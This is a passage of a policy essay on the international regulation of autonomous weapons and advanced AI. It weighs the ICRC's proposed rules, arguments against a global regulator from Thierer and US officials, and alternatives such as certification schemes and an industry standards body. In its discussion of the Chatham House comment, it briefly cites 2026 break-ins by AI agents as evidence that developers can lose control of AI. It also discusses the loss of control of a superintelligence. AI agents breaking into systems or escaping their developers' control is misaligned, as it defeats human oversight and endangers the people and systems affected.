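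The ICRC says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. On this view, the accountability gap is mostly a problem of proof, and software could make proof easier. The code in the Zaporizhzhia drone is probably better evidence of its makers' intentions than a pilot's memory would have been, but an army that wants to hide its intentions can encrypt the code in future drones.

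The moral objection applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) objects that autonomous weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. The premise is that killing a person can be justified only if somebody has weighed the reasons for it. A weapon that matches a human shape to a target profile does not weigh reasons, so it treats even a legitimate target as a piece of data. L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre on civilian victims of conflict, summarises an ICRC report that treats human control as necessary for both human dignity and accountability.

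A sceptic can answer that artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and that whether anyone did makes little difference to the dead. Proponents can reply that a gunner decides to fire at a certain place at a certain time. How much that decision matters is a moral judgement that better technology won't settle. The dignity argument is also narrow, because it supports banning weapons that target people but not restricting a gun that shoots down missiles.

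### Escalation and spread

Some arguments for binding rules are strategic. If two opposing forces both rely on weapons that react within seconds, one side's false alarm could set off a response from the other before any commander understands what has happened. Neither side can test for this in advance, because each keeps its software secret from the other. The ICRC lists escalation among its concerns and warns of unforeseen interactions with enemy systems. Castel and Castel raised a related concern, that governments might go to war more readily if only machines were at risk.

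There is little direct evidence for the escalation argument. Defense One (2021) reported that General John Murray, then the head of US Army Futures Command, doubted that "any human can keep up with a drone swarm". His doubt supports the premise about speed, but he concluded that the United States should discuss how much human involvement it needs. An army that expects to face a swarm has a reason to reject the rule meant to keep the fighting under control. The escalation argument also applies to defensive systems aimed only at objects, which most proponents would allow.

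Autonomous weapons may also spread to armed groups, because many of the parts are cheap civilian goods. The Nvidia computers start at $249 and, unlike the chips in AI data centres, are not subject to US export controls. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track them after a sale, and people resell them through many channels. Ukrainian investigators have linked the same hardware to four families of Russian weapons. Target-recognition software can be just as accessible. The Decoder reports that a Ukrainian company trained one such system on publicly available data.

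But this danger is a weaker argument for a treaty than it seems, because armed groups will not sign one and no government can ban small computers and cameras. A treaty could still reduce the number of finished weapons that states produce, sell and lose. The ICRC points out that mine casualties fell sharply after most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, although the mines have not disappeared. The effect would probably be smaller for drones, since a group that cannot get a finished weapon may be able to assemble one.

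### The ICRC's two-part scheme

Besides autonomous weapons that target people, the ICRC would ban any whose behaviour the user cannot understand, predict and explain, because using one amounts to firing blind. All others would have to meet these conditions:

- **Targets:** the weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, which include military radars.
- **Duration, area and scale:** the rules limit how long it operates, how far it ranges and how many attacks it makes.
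- **Situation:** no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Otherwise it must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The ICRC gives no figures for the limits on time and area, so states would have to negotiate them or leave them to commanders.

A ship's missile defence would meet the proposed rules fairly easily. Its radar is set to detect fast objects on a collision course, and an incoming missile is military by nature. Such air-defence systems generally use simple, rule-based software, according to an ICRC text that the website Derechos reproduces, so their users can predict how they will behave. The gun stays on the ship, and an operator can cancel the engagement. But close to a busy airport, the ban on use around civilians would presumably require turning off the automatic mode.

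A loitering munition that hunts radars could be legal in one place and illegal in another. Military radars are permissible targets, but the munition would have to distinguish their signals from those of civilian radars. It also moves around and may wait a long time while people come and go below. It could meet every condition over an empty desert, with a short time limit and an operator who can call it off, but not over a city, even if the only radar there belonged to the enemy. The target's value would not exempt an army from this limit. The ICRC accepts that, under existing law, commanders may consider how destroying one radar helps to break a whole air-defence system, but only when they weigh proportionality.

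The ban would make a drone that selects individual people illegal everywhere, even if it recognised soldiers very accurately and there were no civilians nearby. Some of the soldiers would be wounded or trying to surrender, and a large swarm that could not recognise this might leave no survivors. Existing law already forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ban would not apply to a drone that locks on to a soldier whom an operator has chosen, so much of today's drone warfare would be unaffected.

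The Zaporizhzhia drone would break the rules for other reasons. It was apparently looking for propane tanks, so the ban on targeting people would not cover it. But a propane tank is not military by nature, the attack took place in a city, and nobody could have called it off because the drone had no antenna.

The scheme's definition of "unpredictable" is open to challenge. The ICRC's detailed discussion concentrates on systems that are opaque or that change their behaviour after activation, but its final list gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples. Read broadly, that list would ban almost any weapon that recognises its targets with modern AI. The scheme's line between people and objects is also open to challenge. Software that targets a tank also kills the crew, and if killing by algorithm violates human dignity, it is hard to see why being inside a tank should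 matter. The legal argument explains the distinction better, because a tank remains a military object and cannot surrender as a person can.

### Why proponents want more than existing law

The ICRC accepts that a rigorous reading of existing humanitarian law would produce many of the limits it wants, but states read the law differently. With an agreed list of limits, designers and commanders would know what they may do. The list could also cover moral objections that the present rules do not address.

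States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. But each state reviews its own weapons, and the United States has never ratified the protocol. Software makes reviewing harder, because a change that affects how a weapon selects or attacks its targets calls for a new review, and a system that keeps learning might need reviews indefinitely.

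Landmines are the main precedent. The CCW's parties restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, with requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. A year later an overwhelming majority of states judged this insufficient and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. The ICRC prefers the example of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle. It says a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work best if adopted before anyone develops them. If Ukrainian drones killed soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, it is too late for that, and mines are the better guide. They are a less encouraging example, because some military powers still refuse to give up mines before their potential enemies do.

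A new treaty would also do little to stop a state from knowingly attacking civilians, since that is already illegal. It would help most with armies that want to obey the law but interpret it loosely.

### What a treaty body could add

Rules alone leave each army to judge its own conduct. An international body could collect regular reports on which autonomous weapons each member has and how it limits their use, and compare national reviews of new weapons against a common standard. After a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, it could send its own investigators, whose findings would be more credible than those of a country at war. These tasks would require states to share military secrets, and outsiders might still struggle to tell what a weapon's software does.

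Almost none of this is in the proposals now before states. The ICRC's list of rules includes no reporting system, outside review or investigating body. Before the November 2026 conference, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, as CNA describes it. Neither that proposal nor the weaker mandate that the conference adopted, as Anews reports it, includes an agency to apply the rules.

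## The case against a worldwide regulator

Thierer's 2023 study is the fullest single case against a worldwide regulator that covers both autonomous weapons and superintelligence. He makes two claims about why such a body would not work and three about the harm it would do:

1. No major power will give up AI capabilities while its rivals are building theirs.
2. Code and chips are harder to control than uranium.
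3. Controls would cost the world useful inventions, including some that would make it safer.
4. Policing the controls would take mass surveillance, which opens the way to repression.
5. Controls could lead to war.

Thierer adds that states have often broken the arms treaties they signed. A reader can reject one of these claims and still accept most of the others, but a few depend on each other in ways he doesn't explain.

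### Rivals that won't hold back

The claim about rivalry would hold even if inspectors could find every chip on earth, because a government can refuse to let them in. Thierer supports it mostly with figures for government spending on AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological dangers, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That month the British government published an AI policy that listed £900 million for computing, including a supercomputer able to run large AI models. American agencies had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in 2022, about three times the 2018 figure, and the public doesn't know what governments spend in secret. On weapons, Thierer points to the landmine treaty, which more than 30 countries refused to sign, including the United States, China, Russia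 and India.

Government spending on supercomputers is weak evidence that a state would build a machine it expected to lose control of. Thierer says no major power will "preemptively tie its hands", which assumes that the state would be giving up an advantage. That claim is fairly strong for weapons, because an autonomous drone is an advantage to the army that owns it. But a superintelligence that nobody can control would not be an advantage, so a government that came to share MIRI's fears would lose little by promising not to build one, provided it could be sure that its rivals wouldn't either.

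Not all governments take the position he predicted, either. China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though supporting oversight in general is much easier than accepting a limit.

### Uranium, chips and code

Thierer, borrowing a comparison from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, argues that uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to work with and useful for very few things, while data and computing power are easy to get and have endless legal uses. He adds that the core of an AI system is code, which has no physical form, and that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. He concludes that the cost of materials, which may have done as much as any treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, would not hold back AI.

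Thierer's claim is now weak for the most advanced AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in a single year, and that AI's demand for energy and materials brings the digital world "back into physical reality". He opposes a global regulator as firmly as Thierer does, so he had no reason to help the other side. Thierer's claim is stronger for what happens after training, because anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and people can share a better training method by email.

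As of 2026, autonomous weapons look harder to regulate than superintelligent AI, though Thierer expected them to be easier because drones and other military robots are "tangible and trackable". A drone is tangible, but the software that makes it autonomous runs on a small civilian computer costing a few hundred dollars, whereas nobody is known to have trained a frontier model without a large data centre.

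The comparison with uranium also affects the claim about repression. Thierer would have good reason to fear a regulator if anyone could build a dangerous AI in a spare room, because it would have to watch everybody. But if building one takes a warehouse full of specialised chips, the regulator can watch the warehouses instead. Evidence that chips are easy to control therefore removes much of the argument about mass surveillance, at least until better algorithms allow small computers to do the same work.

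### Two routes to war

Thierer writes, "Addressing one type of existential risk sometimes can give rise to another, including war." He describes two ways a regime that only partly works could do this. First, careful states could freeze their capabilities while hostile states or armed groups carry on, leaving the careful ones easy targets. Second, states could lose faith in international enforcement and act alone. His example of the second is Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably American and Israeli, that disabled equipment at Iran's uranium-enrichment plants. It also infected computers outside Iran, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Thierer worries that governments will use Stuxnet as a template for sabotaging each other's AI, and that the victims will retaliate.

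But in Thierer's own account, states resort to sabotage because they have no effective alternative, so sabotage is at least as much a danger of having no working regulator as of having one. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* also warns of sabotage but reaches the opposite conclusion from Thierer's. It argues that as a race to superintelligence nears its end, the country in second place has a strong incentive to cripple the leader's programme by any means it can. The objection about exposed states is harder to answer. It applies to any agreement that some states obey and others secretly break, and only good verification can meet it.

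### Permissionless innovation and precaution

The claim about lost inventions doesn't depend on cheating, rivalry or chips. Even a regulator that every state obeyed would delay research, and the better it worked, the more research it would delay. So this is the objection that advocates of a regulator can't answer by designing better inspections.

Thierer starts from "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop new AI capabilities. The opposite is the precautionary principle, under which developers must wait for a regulator's approval. Some legal scholars have proposed "unlawfulness by default", which would require developers to show that a system is harmless before they deploy it. Thierer objects that such rules do harm nobody sees, because people notice accidents but not the medicines no one invented or the companies no one founded.

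Precautionary rules that forbid trials also prevent learning, because engineers improve a technology by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that regulation prevented this kind of learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States. Kratsios also cites nuclear power, which he says could have been a basis for abundance but was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades.

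Some of the lost inventions would have protected people. Thierer believes the best answer to a dangerous technology is often more technology, and he doubts that a regulator could hold back harmful research without holding back other research too. For example, a powered suit that makes a soldier stronger could also help a paralysed person to walk.

The main reply comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose proposals Thierer discusses most. Bostrom says our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Investigators can study an airliner crash and make the next airliner safer, but nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. Thierer answers that Bostrom himself admits halting technology would require nearly ending invention everywhere. But Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, not a general halt, and a regulator can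 do some of that without judging each researcher's intentions. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, limits the size of training runs but doesn't restrict self-driving cars. It would still prevent whatever good a larger general model might do, and nobody can say how much that is.

Thierer also thinks people have panicked like this before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the century did, unless a single world government held all the major weapons of war. No world government appeared, and humanity survived. This is a fair warning against confident predictions, but we can infer little about the odds from one lucky outcome, and the world did have arms control during that time. The number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, and Thierer says nobody can tell how much of the success is due to international agreements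 and how much to the expense of building a bomb.

The disagreement is mostly about whether people would survive the first serious failure. Thierer's argument for learning by experience applies only if they would, but in that case it is a good argument, and a halt would waste time.

### His exception for autonomous weapons

Thierer accepts some precaution, which he thinks is easiest to justify when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He gives automated policing with facial recognition as one case that may need it. He also says everyone would agree that the dangers of killer robots are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that "some degree" of precautionary regulation may be necessary to avoid them. International accords might at least limit the trade in such weapons.

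He then partly retracts this, arguing that much of the progress in robotics comes from civilian products such as self-driving cars and household robots, so strict rules could restrict those too. He adds that a ban on killer robots "would do little to slow or stop the AI arms race". The second point is probably right, but it is not an objection to the ICRC's proposed treaty, which could protect people from weapons that software aims at them even if the AI race continued at full speed. The treaty also would not restrict household robots, because it covers only weapons.

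Superintelligence fits Thierer's conditions for precaution less well. Losing control of it would be irreversible and catastrophic, but the harm is neither tangible nor immediate, and experts disagree about how probable it is. Thierer doesn't say how many of his conditions a danger has to meet. If being catastrophic and irreversible is enough, his standard permits precaution against superintelligence too.

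### Why the US government refuses

The US government's position resembles Thierer's but places more weight on sovereignty. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" efforts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. He spoke the day before the UN launched a yearly forum on AI governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the forum as a platform for discussion, so the US objection extended to bodies that could not give orders.

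Kratsios gave his reasons at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He said AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". He prefers rules for each sector and use that build on laws companies already know. He thinks a preoccupation with risk becomes an excuse for bureaucracy and central control, and that centralizing control in the name of preventing other dangers makes tyranny more likely. He also argued that risk-focused policy protects companies that are already large and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He described joining international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

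In September 2026, President Trump rejected a global attempt to regulate AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he explained, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), and he promised not to "stifle growth". News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that talks there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He saw no reason to pause development and wanted each country to make its own laws.

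Kratsios argued that national action is enough, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. As evidence, he said the US government had worked with leading laboratories to test new models, set up clearing houses for information about software vulnerabilities, and clarified how existing law enforcement powers apply to harmful uses. He also said the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", the term Thierer uses. He believes governments should build their own expertise and institutions and use international cooperation to share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

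Trump wants government documents to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. So when Kratsios rejects control of superintelligence, he seems to mean AI in general, including today's chatbots. He didn't separately address a narrow agreement on machines that outperform humans at everything, but his words would exclude that too.

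The argument for local rules is persuasive about what an AI tutor may teach or what happens to copyright, but much weaker for a danger that crosses borders. Nonzero complained after the 2025 speech that Kratsios had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad engineered with AI's help.

Other countries also have less sovereignty over AI than the argument suggests. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms live outside the United States. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, and *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes this to the US government, not to any technical or business reason. If so, a national government can act quickly and forcefully on frontier AI, which supports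 Kratsios. But the foreign users who lost access presumably had no say in the decision. Kratsios's remedy is for countries to buy American infrastructure and run it themselves, though his office has an obvious interest in those sales.

Advocates of a regulator usually give too little attention to his warning about large companies. An established laboratory can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor can't. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to support common safety standards. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. The high threshold for regulation that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 would spare small developers, but it wouldn't help one that wanted to grow into a rival.

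Few of the governments that spoke shared the United States' position. Britain, France and China all favoured more regulation or cooperation in some form, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Two days earlier, a coalition of twenty countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for a global oversight body (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's stance even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Being outnumbered doesn't make the White House wrong, but it means its reasons are not ones that every major power would share.

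### Machines that might obey the law better

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a ban would kill people. In Thierer's summary of their case, soldiers are frightened, angry and tired, and some of their worst decisions come from emotion. Machines might strike more precisely, and armies that had them might rely less on landmines, carpet bombing and nuclear weapons. Thierer cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) among scholars who conclude that armies have a strong moral obligation to use more robotic technology.

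For example, a soldier at a checkpoint who sees a driver reach under a seat may die if he waits to find out why. A robot can wait, since the worst that can happen is that it is destroyed.

Thierer also presents a reply that Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, made in his 2012 essay "Killing Made Easy": robots make war cheaper and more remote, so governments may fight more often. If robots halved the number of civilians killed in each attack but armies launched three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Thierer is right that nobody can determine in advance whether robots would save lives overall, but that also means nobody can yet cite the lives saved as a reason against a ban.

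A person who operates the checkpoint robot from a distant base is also out of danger and can also wait. Much of the benefit comes from taking the soldier out of danger, which doesn't require software that chooses whom to kill. Similarly, the large improvement in the hit rates of Ukrainian drones came from guidance that steers the drone to a target a person has already picked. A fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with a remotely operated one that has the same sensors. In that comparison, the main advantages of autonomy are speed and independence from a radio link.

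A machine also won't operate within the law unless its owner wants it to. A drone will carry out orders that a soldier might refuse, such as an order to attack a petrol station full of civilians.

### Defence at machine speed

The military argument is based on speed. In its 2021 final report, the congressionally chartered US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that facing fast AI-enabled enemies without using AI would be "an invitation to disaster." In the passage Thierer quotes, the commission said people can't react in time to drone swarms, missiles, or AI-enabled cyber and disinformation attacks. It also found little evidence that America's competitors had procedures as rigorous as America's to ensure their autonomous weapons were lawful.

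Everything on the commission's list is an attack by machines or software, so the argument doesn't justify allowing weapons that select people as targets. The weapons proposals don't cover cyber defence, and the ICRC would let ships keep their automatic missile defences. The real conflict is over defending cities. The ICRC would forbid autonomous fire where civilians are present, but a drone swarm may well attack power stations and apartment blocks, and debris from shooting the drones down may do less harm than the drones would. A treaty could make an exception for weapons that fire only at incoming munitions. Without that exception, the commission's objection is serious, and a government whose cities are under attack would probably ignore the rule.

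The finding about competitors can support either side. If America's rivals are careless, a treaty would mostly restrain careful countries. But those countries already accept the burden of caution, and only a common standard would impose it on the others.

### Whether existing law is enough

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that a ban would fail and that the existing laws of war could serve the same purpose.

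One reason to expect a ban to fail is that armies add autonomy in small steps. An army first adds software that steers, then software that tracks, then software that suggests a target, and finally software that fires. A ban has to draw a line between two of these steps, and an army can stop just short of it and cross it later with a software update. The CCW's parties have partly addressed this by characterising these weapons by what they can do, but the text then presumably covers many weapons whose owners never use them autonomously.

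The claim that existing law is enough has some basis, because distinction and proportionality already apply to every weapon and commanders are already answerable for what they launch. Thierer mentions a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School who drew up eleven precepts for military robots. Some come from the laws of war, such as the requirement that a mission be lawful. Others come from ordinary legal liability, including due care, product liability and criminal negligence, and would let a court hold a manufacturer or programmer responsible even if nobody intended the killing. This addresses the worry that nobody would be to blame, though people bombed by a foreign army can seldom bring a case.

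But lawyers disagree about what existing law requires. The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, is usually understood to rule out weapons that are repugnant to the public conscience, and Thierer reports that some scholars think autonomous weapons violate it. On their reading, existing law is enough because it already bans these weapons, whereas Anderson and Waxman think it makes a ban unnecessary. A commander deciding whether to launch such a weapon can't follow both readings.

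General principles leave that decision to each government. In 2023 more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action on military AI at a conference in The Hague. They agreed that adopting AI too slowly may put an army at a disadvantage, and that adopting it too early may cause accidental harm. Thierer observes that each country can interpret this to fit its own needs. Governments can interpret existing law in the same way, which is probably why some prefer to rely on it.

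## The case for several limited institutions instead of one authority

Some people want far more international control of AI than Thierer does but still think a single agency is the wrong way to get it. They prefer several smaller bodies, each with one job and only the members needed for it.

### Why split the work

The Carnegie Endowment calls such a collection a regime complex, meaning overlapping international arrangements with nobody in overall charge. Climate policy already works like this. Governments negotiate under a UN convention, the Montreal Protocol deals with the ozone layer, the IPCC reviews the science, a separate fund pays for projects, and a network of large cities runs its own programme.

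Carnegie counts four jobs for AI institutions: establishing the facts, setting standards, sharing the benefits with poorer countries and protecting collective security. It gives three reasons for not handing them all to one agency:

1. The jobs differ and have to go ahead at the same time. A quarrel about military AI shouldn't hold up a scientific report.
2. Each job needs different members. Every country may want a say in how the benefits are shared, while a few countries with advanced laboratories could agree on safety tests sooner by themselves.
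3. Treaties are slow, and on many AI questions they will be impossible for years. Informal groups can start with declarations, which existing and new organisations can gradually build into their work.

Carnegie also admits two drawbacks. Without a coordinator, the bodies will duplicate some work and leave other work undone. And a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or set up its own, which is called forum shopping. Carnegie cites cyberspace as a warning, since discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

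The members of a general AI agency would also have trouble agreeing on its purpose. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, points out that AI raises problems of arms control (autonomous weapons), human rights (facial recognition) and development (countries with no AI industry), which call for different policies. States disagree even on one of these alone. When the UN General Assembly voted on its first resolution about autonomous weapons in 2023, five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China and Israel, even though it was nonbinding. Nabil proposes that existing UN agencies handle the AI problems in their own fields, mostly through voluntary frameworks and advice for countries that lack their own experts. He would start with civilian uses, where the great powers disagree less.

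This is a good argument against an agency for AI in general, but a weaker one against an agency with a narrow task. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, mostly covers large training runs and the chips they need, not facial recognition.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a June 2023 comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis reject the IAEA as a model because software doesn't leave the physical traces that let inspectors detect nuclear material. They also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk, and that rushing to control it could do harm. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are some evidence that developers can lose control of AI, but not that the loss could be permanent.

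They would prefer an agency modelled on the IPCC, which would collect evidence from many countries and help negotiators. Another option is to expand the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecoms, because its members already meet regularly to revise its rules. The IPCC's record is a rough guide to what such an agency could achieve. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising. The IPCC also takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment. At that pace, an AI panel would mostly describe models that were no longer in use.

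### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more forceful approach called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, and members would restrict trade with countries it had not certified.

The idea comes largely from civil aviation. ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports, but it can't ground a plane, which is left to other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, checks countries against ICAO's standards itself and can keep a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country fails. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety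 concern.

Suppose a mid-sized country has a few big data centres and a company that wants to train a frontier model. Under the proposal, it would go through these steps:

1. The country passes a law that requires licences for large training runs, for the companies that do them and for large data centres. Trager and colleagues give 10^24 operations and 1,000 chips as possible thresholds for runs and data centres. MIRI would ban runs above the same number of operations.
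2. A national regulator applies the law. Before training begins, the company describes its data, methods and hardware, and the company or an outside evaluator assesses the dangers. The regulator can check that the run really took place on that hardware. If the government can't afford such a regulator, the IAIO will monitor its companies on request, but the government still has to punish offenders.
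3. The IAIO audits the government, to see whether the law meets the international standard and whether officials enforce it.
4. If the country passes, its companies can sell products that contain their AI to other certified countries, and it becomes eligible to buy advanced chips from them.
5. If the country fails, the others refuse those products, and can refuse to sell it chips, until it has fixed the problem.

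In a stricter version, every country must write the trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Punishing a country that cheats usually takes political effort, and each government hopes another will make it. Under this rule the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to make an effort to stop it. But if one or two large markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

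Some evidence suggests that trade rules help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties have failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with a trade component do much better.

But AI differs from aviation in two important ways. A plane has to land somewhere, whereas a customs officer can't tell which model wrote the software in a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. All governments also want to prevent plane crashes, but Trager and colleagues say the great powers' interests in AI partly diverge.

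Each country would supervise its own companies, so foreign inspectors would never need to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. That makes the plan easier to accept and protects commercial secrets, but it also means that the countries with the most dangerous systems would inspect themselves. Hans Blix argued against self-inspection when he ran the IAEA. He compared the agency's work to a lift company's inspections, and said a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible.

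Certification would work best on countries that depend on foreign chips and customers. It could stop a small country from becoming a haven for reckless developers, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, since few countries would give up American AI over a failed audit.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think smaller countries could regulate AI companies together without waiting for Washington or Beijing to join. In an October 2026 commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests before release and independent audits. Most users of the leading American platforms live outside the United States, so the threat of losing access would be serious if the countries kept to it. But a company could respond by withholding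 its best models, and each country would then be tempted to make a separate deal.

### Thierer's alternative

Thierer also wants international cooperation, as long as it is mostly voluntary. His first recommendation is constant communication. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line to defuse crises, and he thinks governments need an equivalent for AI.

Thierer's model for the rest of AI governance is the internet, which no single body runs. Engineers, companies, governments and universities agree on technical standards in several organisations and improve them over time, under the motto "running code and rough consensus". Thierer would do the same for AI with soft law, meaning norms and standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Professional associations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers have already written many of them.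 Committees of officials, companies and civil society groups would coordinate these efforts.

Where agreement among all countries fails, he would turn to small groups. His examples are the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), which published joint principles on technology in 2021, and Digital Nations, a group of ten governments that share expertise. He concedes that Digital Nations may be too small to matter much. He also wants AI developers to build a professional culture of safety, since they are often the first to see a new danger.

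Thierer even allows for an AI body, modelled on the IAEA or ICAO, that could "help craft or even enforce voluntary best practices" and award seals of approval after audits. He calls both agencies quangos, meaning non-governmental organisations with some official duties. But governments created both by agreement with one another, and both are considerably stronger than the body he wants. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, for example, must accept the IAEA's inspections.

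The comparison with the internet has a more basic problem. Companies follow internet standards out of self-interest, because otherwise their equipment can't connect to everyone else's. But an AI company can get its model to customers sooner by skipping a safety test. Voluntary standards work well when everybody gains by doing the same thing, and much less well when somebody has to give something up.

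### The record so far

The UN now has a scientific panel much like the one Afina and Lewis wanted. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy. Both bodies give countries without AI companies a chance to be heard, but neither can limit what anyone builds.

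Governments have discussed military AI at a series of summits called REAIM, short for "responsible AI in the military domain". The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The summits have kept military AI on the agenda but lost the support of the two countries that matter most.

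The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that armed forces should review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration bans no weapons, and it has no inspectors, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed what any army does.

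Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations under the White House accord of September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is one page long and voluntary, and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning something more permanent, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but it has no track record yet. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early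 in 2027.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, define what the companies' existing safety promises require, and accredit independent auditors. The founders haven't decided whether it would test models itself. The same report says the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the work stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public. The three companies are acting alone because officials then told them to agree on standards among themselves first.

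*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' model for SAFA is FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, but only because the law requires nearly all of them to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 adds that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

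SAFA is also open to Kratsios's objection that such rules protect large companies, because the largest companies would write them. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that laboratories can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that people could see them as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

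### Choosing the weakest rule

Meta's absence from SAFA illustrates the most serious objection to this approach. If there are many bodies and membership is optional, the company or army that takes the greatest risks can join the one with the weakest rules, or join none. The careful ones join the strict body, bear the costs of complying and fall behind their competitors.

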